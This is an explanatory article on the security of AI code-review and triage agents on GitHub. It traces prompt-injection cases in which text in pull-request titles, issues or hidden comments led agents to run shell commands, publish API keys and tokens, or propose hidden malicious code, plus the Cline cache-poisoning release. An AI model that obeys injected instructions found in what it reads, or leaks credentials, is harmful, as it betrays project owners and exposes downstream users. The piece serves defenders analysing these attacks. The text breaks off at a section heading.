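# AI code reviewers with permission to run code: the risks, and read-only modes as a safeguard

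## How AI code review runs and what the reviewer may do

In AI code review, a language model examines a proposed change to a software project before anyone accepts it. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a proposed change is submitted as a pull request. It has a title, a written description and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Traditionally a maintainer, someone with the right to alter the project, reads the diff, leaves comments, and merges the change into the project or rejects it. An AI reviewer does some of the reading and commenting, often without being asked.

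GitHub sells Copilot code review, which gives each change to several AI reviewers and combines their findings. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), GitHub's experiments with its two cheaper tiers covered 1.4 million pull requests, and the median review took about four minutes. The median cost per review in GitHub's tests ranged from $0.19 on the cheapest tier to $7.90 on the most thorough.

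Many projects build their own reviewer from parts that the model companies supply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an "action", a ready-made component that runs the company's coding tool inside GitHub's automation service. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI action. These numbers give an order of magnitude at best, because one file may produce thousands of reviews or none, some files will set the tool to sort bug reports instead of reviewing code, and a search for three names misses Copilot and every other product.

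The security problem arises because anyone with an account can open a pull request on a public project, so the AI reviewer processes text from strangers. Many reviewers also have permission to do much more than read.

### From pull request to posted review

When someone opens a pull request, GitHub registers an event. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, checks whether the repository contains a workflow for that event. A workflow is a file that lists the steps to run and the events that start them. If the repository has one, GitHub executes the steps on a runner, usually a virtual machine that exists only for the job, though some projects use their own machines. Microsoft notes in an account of AI workflows that the runner may also receive credentials, including cloud passwords, tokens for publishing packages, keys for outside services, and the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which a workflow uses to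 act on the repository. GitHub calls a stored credential of this kind a secret.

A review workflow commonly begins with a checkout, which copies the repository's files onto the runner's disk, and then starts the AI component. Microsoft describes one such component, Claude Code Action, as a wrapper around Anthropic's general agent software. It parses the event, fetches the text of the pull request, builds the prompt, sets the permissions for each tool and hands over to the agent. The prompt is the text the model receives. It contains the owner's review instructions and the title, description and diff that the stranger wrote.

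The model then works in a loop, which makes it an agent. It can respond with a request to use a tool, for example to open a file, search for a function or run the tests. Software on the runner carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a review instead of another request, and the workflow posts that review as a comment on the pull request. On a public project, anyone can read the comment, including the person who proposed the change.

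### The model proposes and the harness acts

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. The software around it, called the harness, finds tool requests in the model's output, checks them against the permissions, and either runs or blocks them.

A bad request can therefore stop in two places. The model may decline to make it, but that depends on training and is not guaranteed. Or the harness may refuse to execute it, which works however the model behaves, as long as the harness's rule covers the case. Microsoft found a case in Claude Code Action that the rule did not cover. Anthropic supported running shell commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with credentials stripped from their environment. But the file-reading tool ran in the main process, outside that sandbox, and could access the key the workflow used to pay for its model.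 Anthropic closed the gap on 5 May 2026, in Claude Code 2.1.128, by blocking the tool from reading a set of sensitive system files.

The harness also determines what enters the prompt and how much authority it carries. Coding tools load project instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, as guidance from the project's owner. Isbarov and colleagues write that refusing an instruction in a description is model behaviour, while loading such a file as authoritative is harness behaviour. If the harness takes the file from a stranger's branch, the model cannot tell that the owner didn't write it.

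### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that a model processes, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes part of what a visitor typed into a form. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a person persuades a chatbot to say something its maker forbids. He argues that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor, when whoever runs the agent bears the losses.

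Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent, because the owner's instructions, the diff and the tool results all end up in one sequence of tokens (word fragments). A harness can label text written by a stranger and add a warning, and training can teach the model to take both into account. But the labels and the warning are also tokens in that sequence, and the model has no mechanism that blocks an instruction based on its source.

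Injected instructions are hard to guard against in code review because diffs are full of legitimate instructions, such as installation notes, comments that tell the next programmer to update a table first, and descriptions that explain how to test the fix. A good reviewer has to understand all of these and should sometimes follow them. A maintainer looking at the same page may not see the injected instruction. Microsoft observed attempts in public repositories that placed it in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but which remains in the raw text the model receives.

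Isbarov and colleagues describe the leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions in a pull request's description, but a stranger who fails can open another pull request. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison discusses a study in which researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. He doubts that reliable defences will arrive soon. Given that evidence, it would be rash to give a reviewer permissions that are safe only if the model resists every attack.

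### Why GitHub withholds secrets from forks

A stranger cannot write to somebody else's repository, so they usually make a fork (a personal copy), change the code there and open a pull request to the original. GitHub's ordinary trigger for running workflows on pull requests is `pull_request`. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this trigger takes the workflow file from the merge commit, which is the project as it would look with the change applied. A stranger can therefore rewrite the workflow itself. To reduce the risk, GitHub makes the token read-only for pull requests from forks, withholds other secrets, and uses approval policies to limit the theft of computing time.

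When a pull request comes from a branch of the same repository, the run gets the usual secrets because the author already has write access, as the runner vendor RunsOn notes. Runs for pull requests from forks don't get secrets by default, but administrators of private repositories can choose to send them.

For public projects, the restriction got in the way of harmless chores such as labelling or commenting on a stranger's pull request, which require a token with write access. GitHub (2021) gave this as its reason for adding a second trigger, `pull_request_target`. A workflow started by this trigger has access to the repository's secrets and can hold a token with write access, but GitHub takes the workflow file from the original repository, where the stranger cannot change it. Since 8 December 2025, the workflow and the default checkout have always come from the project's default branch,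 so an outdated, vulnerable copy on another branch no longer runs (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025).

The arrangement is safe as long as no step executes the stranger's code. Workflow authors make it unsafe when they check out the fork and run its tests, which the stranger controls, so that they can test outside contributions with secrets available. Security people call this a "pwn request". The checkout alone executes nothing, according to GitHub's guide. The danger comes from the next step that builds, installs or tests the code, and even a configuration file can be enough to run the stranger's commands.

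On 18 June GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its checkout action, which refuses the common forms of the mistake by default but does not check code that a workflow fetches by other means. GitHub then announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that public repositories would block the `pull_request_target` trigger unless a policy explicitly allows it. Enforcement was moved from 2 November to 2 December. Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

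An AI reviewer normally needs a key for the model provider, which is a secret, and permission to post a comment. Under these rules, a `pull_request` run from a fork gets neither. An owner who wants every outside contribution reviewed automatically therefore has a strong reason to switch to `pull_request_target`, which Isbarov and colleagues call the natural configuration for that purpose. GitHub's condition for using this trigger safely is that the workflow only inspects the outside contributor's code as data. That condition is hard to meet with an agent, because what the agent reads helps determine what it does next.

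### Four levels of permission

In an invented example, a stranger opens a pull request titled "Fix time-zone rounding" from a fork of a small public library for handling dates. The diff corrects a few lines, adds a setup script, and puts a comment above the corrected function telling automated reviewers to run the script before they judge the change. At worst, the model takes the comment for a real instruction and tries to comply, and what happens then depends on its permissions.

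#### Diff text only

The harness sends the model the title, description and diff, takes text back, and offers no tools, so nothing can run the script. The review might falsely state that the script ran without errors, but this would change nothing on the runner. The stranger can still influence the review itself. They could instead write a comment saying that another team has already checked the function, or asking outright for approval. This is verdict manipulation, and the harm it does depends on how much weight the verdict carries. The harm is small if a maintainer also reads the diff. If a workflow automatically merges whatever the reviewer approves, a misleading comment is enough to get the stranger's code into the project.

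#### Reading the repository

The agent can now open files beyond the diff, which helps an honest review. Help Net Security gives an example from GitHub in which one reviewer warned that an app would crash when a product was missing. A separate file showed that the app already handled this case, so Copilot had grounds to drop the warning. The instruction to run the script fails here too because the agent has no tool to run it, but the agent can open the script and may well report that it looks suspicious.

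Read access can expose credentials even when the project is public, because the runner also holds data that isn't part of the project. Isbarov and colleagues found that the standard checkout step wrote the repository token into a configuration file among the copied files, and in Microsoft's case the file-reading tool could reach the key. If the stranger used the comment to ask the reviewer to quote such a file, the posted review would publish the credential. The safety of read-only access therefore depends on which files the harness lets the agent read.

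#### Running commands

At this point the script runs as an ordinary program. It does what the stranger wrote, with the rights of the account that started it, and the model can't undo the effects by refusing later.

The damage the script can do depends on the trigger and on any sandbox. In a `pull_request` run from a fork, it would have access to a read-only token and no other secrets, but could waste computing time, use the runner's network connection or tamper with files to mislead the rest of the review. Without secrets, however, the reviewer usually cannot call its model, so a working reviewer of outside contributions is more likely to run under `pull_request_target`. The default checkout then contains the project's own files, and the stranger's script is present only if the workflow or the agent fetches the fork's code. If the agent then follows the instruction in the code comment and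 runs the script, it completes a pwn request, even though the workflow itself has no step that executes the fork's code. The script can then take every credential that a sandbox does not hide from it. On a machine that the project owns and reuses, it may also reach internal systems or leave something behind for the next job, which is why GitHub tells owners to isolate such runners and not to reuse them.

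#### Writing files or repository content

Edits to files on the runner disappear with the machine unless a later step builds or commits them, but edits to the repository stay. If the reviewer can run commands and the token has write access, the stranger's script could commit malicious code to the library itself, and everyone who installs the next version would get it.

An agent can also have write permission without a shell. It could not run the setup script, but someone could reword the comment to ask it to copy the script's lines into a file that the project's build later runs on another machine. Microsoft describes a similar case in a fork of a large documentation project, where an AI bot handled incoming issues with tools for searching the repository, reading files and opening pull requests. Someone filed an issue disguised as a feature request, and the bot added hidden malicious code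 to a documentation page and proposed the change. A maintainer or an automatic merge would still have had to accept it. Microsoft believes the person was using the fork to test which instructions worked.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb are commonly used to judge such combinations. One is the "lethal trifecta", which Willison published in June 2025. He argues that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If any one of the three is missing, the theft cannot be completed.

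For the date library, two parts of the trifecta are always present. The stranger's diff is untrusted content, and the public review comment can carry data out even if the agent has no network tool. Only the third part, access to private data, can be adjusted. An agent that sees only the diff text has no private data within reach. If it can read files, the trifecta is complete as soon as a token or key is readable on the runner, and if it can run commands, the trifecta is complete whenever the script can access secrets.

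The trifecta covers only theft, so it excludes a reviewer that damages a project without stealing anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and widens the third condition. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: (A) it processes untrustworthy input; (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data; (C) it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should validate its actions. Microsoft recommends the rule for AI workflows on GitHub.

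| Permission in the invented case | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Diff text only | Incomplete, no private data in reach | A and C, within the rule |
| Reading, with a credential readable on the runner | Complete | A, B and C, needs supervision |
| Running commands, with secrets in reach | Complete | A, B and C, needs supervision |
| Writing to the repository, no secrets readable | Incomplete, nothing to steal | A and C, or all three if the repository counts as a sensitive system |

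The owner of the date library could satisfy the rule by giving up any one property. To drop A, the owner has to limit reviews to pull requests from known contributors, which excludes the strangers whose code most needs checking. To drop B, the owner has to keep every credential where the agent and its commands cannot reach it. To drop C, the owner has to hold each review until a maintainer has looked at it, and Meta itself warns that people confirm approval prompts blindly.

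The rule is weakest in the last row of the table. A reviewer with no secrets but the power to commit code can do serious harm, and whether the rule forbids this depends on how "sensitive systems" is read. Willison had welcomed the addition of changing state to the rule, but then added an objection to his post *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and changing state as safe, and he thought this was wrong even when no private data is involved. A strict reading that counts any repository other people install from as a sensitive system avoids the problem here.

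The first row also has a gap. Meta says the rule does not protect against lower-consequence results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. In code review, that misinformation can be a false approval, and an injection can cause one even when the reviewer sees only the diff and follows both rules.

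## Claude Code Security Review: a pull-request title that led to shell commands

On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan described how a pull request's title could make an AI reviewer publish its project's credentials. Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the same pattern on products from Google and GitHub. He called it "Comment and Control", after "command and control", the channel an intruder uses to steer hijacked machines. The attacker needed no server because GitHub was the channel: they could send the instruction in a pull request and read the stolen data in a comment.

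Claude Code Security Review is a GitHub action that checks proposed changes for vulnerabilities. Anthropic launched it in August 2025 and describes it in *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* as analysing every pull request automatically. It is separate from the more general Claude Code Action and much less widely used. A listing by the security vendor StepSecurity, *anthropics/claude-code-security-review*, counts 126 open-source projects using it.

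### From the title to the comment

ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reprints Guan's post, which traces the attack through the action's source code. The action pasted the pull request's title into its prompt without sanitising it. Guan worded his title so that the model mistook part of it for the action's own instructions.

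Those instructions called for shell commands, which the harness allowed. The action had started Claude Code without a pre-approval list or tool restrictions, so a program meant to read a diff and comment on it also had shell access.

The commands could reach credentials because the action passed all its environment variables to the Claude Code process. Environment variables are named values that one program passes to the programs it starts, and workflows commonly use them to supply secrets. In Guan's test, the commands read the project's Anthropic key and its `GITHUB_TOKEN`. They could have read any other secret the owner had given the workflow in the same way.

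Claude returned its review as structured data that listed the output of the commands as a security finding. The action posted the finding as a comment on the pull request without checking it for credentials. The same output went into the workflow's log, which project members seldom open. An attacker could collect it from there without leaving a trace in the pull request's conversation.

Guan ran this in a demonstration repository. He names no outside project that lost a key through the Anthropic action and gives no success rate, so his test shows that the attack can work from start to finish but not how often Claude would have complied. He reported the flaw in October 2025, so the test is weak evidence of how newer models would respond to the same title.

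### Which removal would have broken the chain

Every step depended on something the action's designers or the repository's owner had allowed. The table takes these away one at a time.

| What is removed | Effect on the attack | Cost to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' ability to start the workflow | Stops it, unless someone trusted brings in the text | No automatic review of strangers' code |
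| The title in the prompt | Stops this version; the description and diff remain | Very small |
| The shell | Stops it, because no command can run | The reviewer cannot run tests |
| Credentials within the shell's reach | Commands run but find nothing to steal | None, but harder to set up |
| The public comment | Closes one exit; the log stays open | Findings wait for a maintainer |

Removing the title from the prompt is a weak fix, because the reviewer still has to read the diff, which a stranger also writes. Keeping all outside text out of the initial prompt doesn't help much either if the agent can fetch it later. Daelman's report *PromptPwnd*, published by the security company Aikido in December 2025, describes tests of Claude Code Action with the check on who can trigger it turned off. An attacker who could start such a workflow could almost always get it to leak a privileged repository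 token, even when Claude fetched the attacker's text with its own tools.

Removing the credentials would work, but Claude Code needs one of them, the Anthropic key, to call its model. The owner or the vendor would have to keep that key somewhere the agent's commands cannot read it.

The shell was the easiest capability to remove, because the action could have read the diff, searched the surrounding code and written its findings without one. The attack Guan carried out would then have failed however the model interpreted the title. Removing the shell would not have protected every credential, since Microsoft later found that a file-reading tool in Claude Code Action could reach a key by itself. But it would have stopped strangers from running programs through this flaw, and the remaining risk would have depended on which files the agent could open.

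### When the attack does not work

Guan acknowledges that GitHub blocks the attack by default by withholding secrets from forks. The attack works only on repositories that give secrets to runs outsiders can start, for instance through `pull_request_target`. He says such repositories exist but doesn't estimate how many. Headlines about three vulnerable products left out this condition, which considerably reduces the number of exposed projects. Still, owners who want outside contributions reviewed automatically have a reason to use `pull_request_target`.

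The attack also fails if a maintainer has to approve each outside run and looks at the pull request first. The maintainer would have had a good chance of noticing this instruction because it was in the title. An instruction hidden in the description or deep in a long diff would be easier to miss.

By default, Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex action run only when the person who triggers them has write permission on the repository, a check that Security Review did not rely on. Daelman points out that a single setting in each action lets anyone trigger it. For Codex, an attacker would also need the owner to have weakened a second setting, which by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner.

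### Google's and GitHub's agents

The other two products in Guan's post are not code reviewers. Google's Gemini CLI Action was answering issues, the bug reports and requests that people file on a project, when text in an issue and its comments led it to post its own API key publicly. GitHub's Copilot agent, which is separate from Copilot code review, writes code for issues assigned to it. Guan hid instructions in an issue where a person viewing the page would not see them, and the agent put credentials into a pull request. The researchers reported getting past protections that GitHub had added to this agent and that Claude Code Security Review and the Gemini action lacked. A project member first had to assign the issue to Copilot, whereas the other two agents started without any action by the victim.

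### PromptPwnd, four months earlier

Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of one prompt-injection pattern across three major agents. Aikido had already claimed a first of its own in December, when it used the name PromptPwnd for workflows that put outsiders' text into a prompt and give the agent tools and powerful credentials. Its report covered Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's AI Inference, but documented a complete attack on only one of them, in a Google workflow.

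Google used Gemini to sort issues in Gemini CLI's public repository. The workflow placed each issue's title and body in environment variables before inserting them into the prompt. This is a sound defence against an older attack in which issue text becomes part of a shell command, but the model still received the full text. The agent had a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a repository token that could change issues and pull requests.

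Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, this agent was limited to four commands, one to print text and three to view, comment on and edit issues. Daelman filed an issue about a broken login button and added text disguised as part of the project instruction file. The model followed that text and used the editing command to write the Gemini key and the repository token into the issue. Aikido did this in a private copy of the repository with test credentials and says it touched no valid Google tokens. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

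The case suggests that simply listing what the agent may do is not enough. Google's list was short, and every command on it had an obvious use in sorting issues. But one of them could publish text, and the commands had access to the credentials.

Outsiders can check this part of the report fairly well, because Aikido printed the relevant lines of the workflow, listed the tools and credentials, and reported the flaw through Google's bounty programme. Aikido also makes the broader claim that at least five Fortune 500 companies (the largest American companies by revenue) were "impacted", but it doesn't name them. In context, "impacted" seems to mean that the companies had workflows with this weakness, and the report describes no theft from any of them. Daelman also writes that only some of the workflows have confirmed exploit paths. According to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can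 be turned against you*, Aikido was withholding some of its evidence while it worked with affected companies. That is a normal reason to withhold evidence, but the number still depends on Aikido's own account, and Aikido sells a scanner that looks for this problem.

Aikido published free detection rules that anyone can run on workflow files they have access to. A match shows that the risky elements are present together, but not that an attack would succeed. Outsiders can't run the rules on a company's private repositories, so they can't use them to confirm the five.

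### Scores, bounties and missing advisories

Anthropic accepted Guan's report and rated the flaw 9.3, then 9.4, on CVSS, a standard 10-point severity scale on which 9 and above is critical. It paid $100 for the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* dates the payment to November 2025 and says Anthropic first asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub tokens. A CVSS score doesn't reflect how many repositories are set up in the vulnerable way, which may partly explain why the payment was small for a flaw rated critical. Anthropic has not published its reasoning.

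Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the Copilot report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, but described the behaviour as an architectural limitation it had already identified. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes that GitHub published a security roadmap the same month, with plans for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

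Both companies made narrow fixes. Anthropic blocked only the command Guan had used to find the credentials, and Guan replied that other ordinary commands give the same result. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google added warnings to its model's instructions but did not change the agent's tools. He believes the attack on Anthropic's action still works in principle, which is plausible, but he did not retry the full attack after the fix.

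None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, which security teams use to track known flaws in a public catalogue. A workflow can specify one version of an action and keep running it for years. Scanning tools warn owners about old versions by looking up CVE numbers, so they could not flag the vulnerable ones here. The Next Web offers a partial excuse, that prompt injection is more a behaviour of the model than a bug in code and the industry has no settled way to disclose it. That fits Anthropic's case poorly, because the missing tool restriction was in the action's code, where Anthropic could patch it. Practice may be changing, since Anthropic did assign a CVE number after researchers presented new flaws in Anthropic, Google and OpenAI coding agents in August 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*.

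### Who has to prevent it

Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and added security considerations to the documentation, warning that the action is for trusted pull requests only. On this view, the repository owner decides who may submit changes to the reviewer and is responsible for the consequences. The write-permission defaults in Claude Code Action and the Codex action reflect the same view.

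There is a reasonable case for it, because no vendor can promise a model that resists every injected instruction, and only the owner knows which contributors deserve trust. Under the Rule of Two, an owner who keeps untrustworthy input away from the reviewer may still give it access to secrets and the ability to act.

Guan compares the agent to a new employee, who should get only the tools, secrets and network access that the job requires. He wants the vendor or owner to list what is permitted instead of blocking dangerous commands one by one. For Claude Code, he recommends the `--allowedTools` setting. This setting pre-approves the listed tools but does not by itself remove the others, so if the reviewer doesn't need a shell, it is better to remove it outright.

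Guan has the stronger argument about this action. Restricting who can submit pull requests controls who starts the review, but a trusted colleague's pull request may contain text copied from a stranger, and an agent with tools may find more such text in issues and comments. A security reviewer that is safe only on trusted code is also least useful for the changes that most need a security review. Anthropic also chose the tool settings itself. Its fix restricted a single command, when the same place in the code allowed it to remove shell access entirely for every user of the action.

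Operators also need to know what they are responsible for. Anthropic's help article introducing the feature to customers, *Automated security reviews in Claude Code*, does not mention prompt injection or trusted pull requests. It says that the action will review every pull request, and recommends configuring it for all repositories that contain production code.

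## The Cline release of February 2026 and the harm write access allows

On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of the command-line package of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. It stayed up for about eight hours on npm, the public registry from which programmers install JavaScript software. The attacker probably got in through an AI agent on Cline's GitHub repository that read new bug reports and drafted first responses. The agent did not review code. It could run shell commands but had no permission to change Cline's source code, so an attacker needed to go through a second, more powerful job to publish a release.

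### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) dates the weakness to 21 December 2025, when Cline added a triage workflow built on Claude Code Action. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue. An attacker could get the agent to run code of their choosing on the runner by putting instructions in the issue's title, much as Guan did with a pull request's title in Claude Code Security Review.

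On its own, this gave the attacker little, because the workflow's token could read the repository and edit issues but could not push code. According to security researcher Adnan Khan's *Clinejection*, the only other secret directly within reach was the Anthropic key.

The job did, however, share a build cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test releases. A build cache stores files such as downloaded libraries so later runs don't have to fetch them again. Any workflow running on the default branch could use it, even one with no caching steps in its definition. An attacker in control of the triage job could therefore replace the stored files with altered ones. The nightly job looked up cache entries by name without checking which job had written them, so it would restore the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

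Anyone who took the credentials from the nightly job could also publish ordinary releases of Cline's command-line package and of its editor extension on two marketplaces. Khan explains that both marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, not to one extension, and that on npm Cline used the same package for nightly and ordinary releases. Rizwan says Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors had separate credentials that the weakness never exposed.

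### The missed reports and the wrong token

Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January. He followed up by email and direct message, got no substantive answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page that staff used to confirm the change showed no active tokens.

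On 10 February Khan forwarded an anonymous email whose sender claimed to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything, but one token still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked that token.

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script, which installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, when someone installed the package. Rizwan calls this benign, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project and Cline's own program was unchanged. Likhith (2026), writing for StepSecurity in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, judges it much more harshly because OpenClaw has broad access to the machine and keeps running in the background after the user removes Cline. Likhith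 also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but it probably did not apply, because it affected versions before 2026.1.29 and the script asked for the latest one. Neither account reports anyone misusing the installed copies, but the intruder could have put any other program in the same script.

StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised version. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports this as roughly 4,000 developer systems. Downloads aren't a reliable count of systems, because one machine can download a package many times, and automated builds routinely do. Cline's editor extensions were not affected, and its audit of every release since 21 December found no other unauthorised version.

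### How much of the route is established

Someone certainly stole and used an npm token. The earlier stages are less certain, and Rizwan describes them as what an attacker "could" do. Khan found unusual failures in the nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February. They left a trace typical of a cache-tampering tool he had published, which is fairly good evidence that someone altered the cache. He says it is unclear how they got in, but calls the triage agent the most obvious path. In his own copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed an instruction in an issue title every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. The Next Web presents the injected title as the known cause, though neither Khan nor Cline goes that far.

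### Which links a code review would share

A reviewer's prompt contains the pull request's title, just as the triage agent's prompt contained the issue title. If the reviewer has a shell, an injected instruction can start a program on the runner in the same way. The model may refuse the instruction in either role. The Next Web reports that in late February an autonomous bot tried to manipulate a Claude-based reviewer with a doctored configuration file, and that Claude noticed and refused.

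Whether a reviewer can affect a release job through the cache depends on the trigger that starts the reviewer. GitHub's *Dependency caching reference* explains that when a run started by `pull_request` creates a cache entry, only re-runs of that same pull request can restore it, so a nightly release job would never load it. A reviewer started by `pull_request_target` runs in the context of the default branch, and until June 2026 it could write to the cache that release jobs use.

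Attackers used that route in May 2026 against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to InfoQ (2026), they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes by combining an unsafe `pull_request_target` workflow with a poisoned cache. InfoQ does not attribute any of this to an AI agent. The attack matters for AI reviewers because once a stranger's code runs under this trigger, a pull request can reach the release job as easily as an issue can.

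Cline removed its AI triage workflows, stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with credentials that GitHub Actions obtains afresh for each release. Short-lived credentials would have prevented the Cline release of 17 February, because the intruder used a token more than a week after Cline had removed the workflows. They would not have stopped an intruder who published from inside the nightly job. TanStack, for example, already published with short-lived credentials when it was attacked. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the malicious versions went out under TanStack's legitimate publishing identity, although nobody had modified the publishing workflow. Removing the cache from Cline's nightly job prevents an intruder from publishing that way, whatever kind of credential the job uses.

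GitHub has since closed this link between jobs for everyone on its main service. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026), dated 26 June, announced that a run gets read-only access to the default branch's cache if an outsider can trigger it. Outsiders could trigger Cline's triage job by opening an issue, so under the new rule that job could no longer alter the cache that the nightly job restored. The change does not cover other things one job leaves for another, such as files on a reused runner.

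### Claude Code Action: write access and a failed check

In the Cline case, the owner had chosen to let strangers start the agent, but a flaw that GMO Flatt Security reported to Anthropic in January 2026 affected owners who had not. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how Claude Code Action, which is used for reviews as well as triage, had read and write access by default to a repository's code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files. The main protection was a check that whoever started the action had write permission on the repository.

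The check made an exception for GitHub Apps, the automated accounts that tools use on GitHub. It let every app through regardless of its permissions, presumably because administrators choose which apps to install. But anyone can register an app, and an app can open an issue or a pull request on a public repository where it isn't installed. Only one of the action's two modes separately confirmed that a person had started it.

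If an attacker's text got past the check, it could lead the agent to disclose credentials that the attacker could exchange for a token with write access. With that token, the attacker could commit code directly, without needing the model, a shared cache or a nightly job. They could also rewrite the workflows that run with the project's secrets.

Anthropic's own repository for the action ran a similar workflow. An attacker could have changed the action, and projects that use it would then have run the altered version with whatever access they had given it. The Next Web puts the number of downstream projects in the thousands, which is plausible given the roughly 30,300 files that Isbarov and colleagues found. A project that had fixed the action to an exact commit would have kept running the old code, so RyotaK's claim that every downstream repository would have been compromised is too strong.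 RyotaK shows a test commit made through the flaw but reports no attacker using it.

GMO Flatt reported the failed check on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by refusing apps by default in the second mode as well. Work on related weaknesses continued until April, and version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes. Anthropic scored the vulnerabilities 7.8 on the CVSS 4.0 severity scale and paid $4,800 in total. It had scored the flaw in Claude Code Security Review 9.4, although far fewer projects use that action.

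RyotaK found a second problem, more like Cline's. Anthropic's example workflow for triaging issues, which many projects copied, let anyone start the agent by using the same setting that Cline had chosen. Anthropic described the setting as risky in its documentation and reserved it for workflows with very limited permissions, such as permission only to edit issues.

Even permission to edit issues could let an attacker give instructions to a second, more privileged Claude workflow. Suppose a trusted colleague files an issue that calls on that workflow. The attacker could change the text after the colleague has passed the permission check but before the agent reads it, and the agent would then treat the attacker's words as the colleague's. Anthropic fixed this by making the action ignore text edited after the run started. As with the cache at Cline, a job with fewer permissions alters something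 that a job with more permissions accepts because of where it comes from.

### The triage bot with no shell

The documentation bot that Microsoft observed had no shell and no cache to tamper with. A feature request steered it with a list of steps, each matching one of its tools for searching, reading and opening pull requests. If someone had merged the malicious edit it proposed, the page would have run a script in visitors' browsers and sent the attacker the tokens that kept them logged in. The attack would have harmed the site's readers without anything harmful having to happen on the runner.

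Requiring a merge protects a project well if someone carefully reviews every diff first. It offers less protection where maintainers trust their own bot more than a stranger, because the stranger's changes appear under the bot's name. The same problem can arise with AI reviewers, since Microsoft notes that some can modify files, make commits or open follow-up pull requests. A reviewer that offers to fix what it finds needs roughly the permissions this bot had.

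### What each restriction stops

The three cases involve different permissions, and removing one does not remove the others.

| Route to harm | What the agent needs | What can still stop the harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | A tool that runs commands | A sandbox, or the absence of secrets on the runner | Remove the shell |
| Repository write | A token that can commit, or a tool that proposes changes | For a proposal, the person who merges it; for a direct commit, any rules protecting the branch | Give the agent a read-only token and no tool for proposing changes |
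| State that a later job trusts | A way to alter a cache, an issue or another shared item | Checks in the later job | Stop outsiders' runs from altering it, or stop the privileged job from using it |

Removing shell access would have stopped the Cline attack at the start, because the attacker needed to run code to alter the cache, but it would have made no difference to the documentation bot. A read-only repository token would have prevented an attacker from using Claude Code Action's token to commit code. Cline's triage workflow already had a read-only token, but that restriction applied only to the source code, and the job could still change other things, including the cache.

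Owners who assess one workflow at a time can miss the third route. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, counts an agent's properties within a single session. Applied to Cline's triage job, it would have flagged the risk to the Anthropic key but not to the publishing credentials, which were in a different job that processed no text from strangers and had no AI agent. To find this route, an owner has to list what each job leaves behind and which other jobs use it. The same check applies to designs such as GitHub Agentic Workflows, which keep the agent read-only and move writing into a separate job, because that job acts on the agent's output.

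## Claude Code's print mode and tool lists: what each setting restricts

A single flag can remove shell access from a reviewer built on Claude Code. Several other settings seem to do the same but don't, so an owner who picks the wrong one leaves the reviewer with shell access.

### Print mode removes the person

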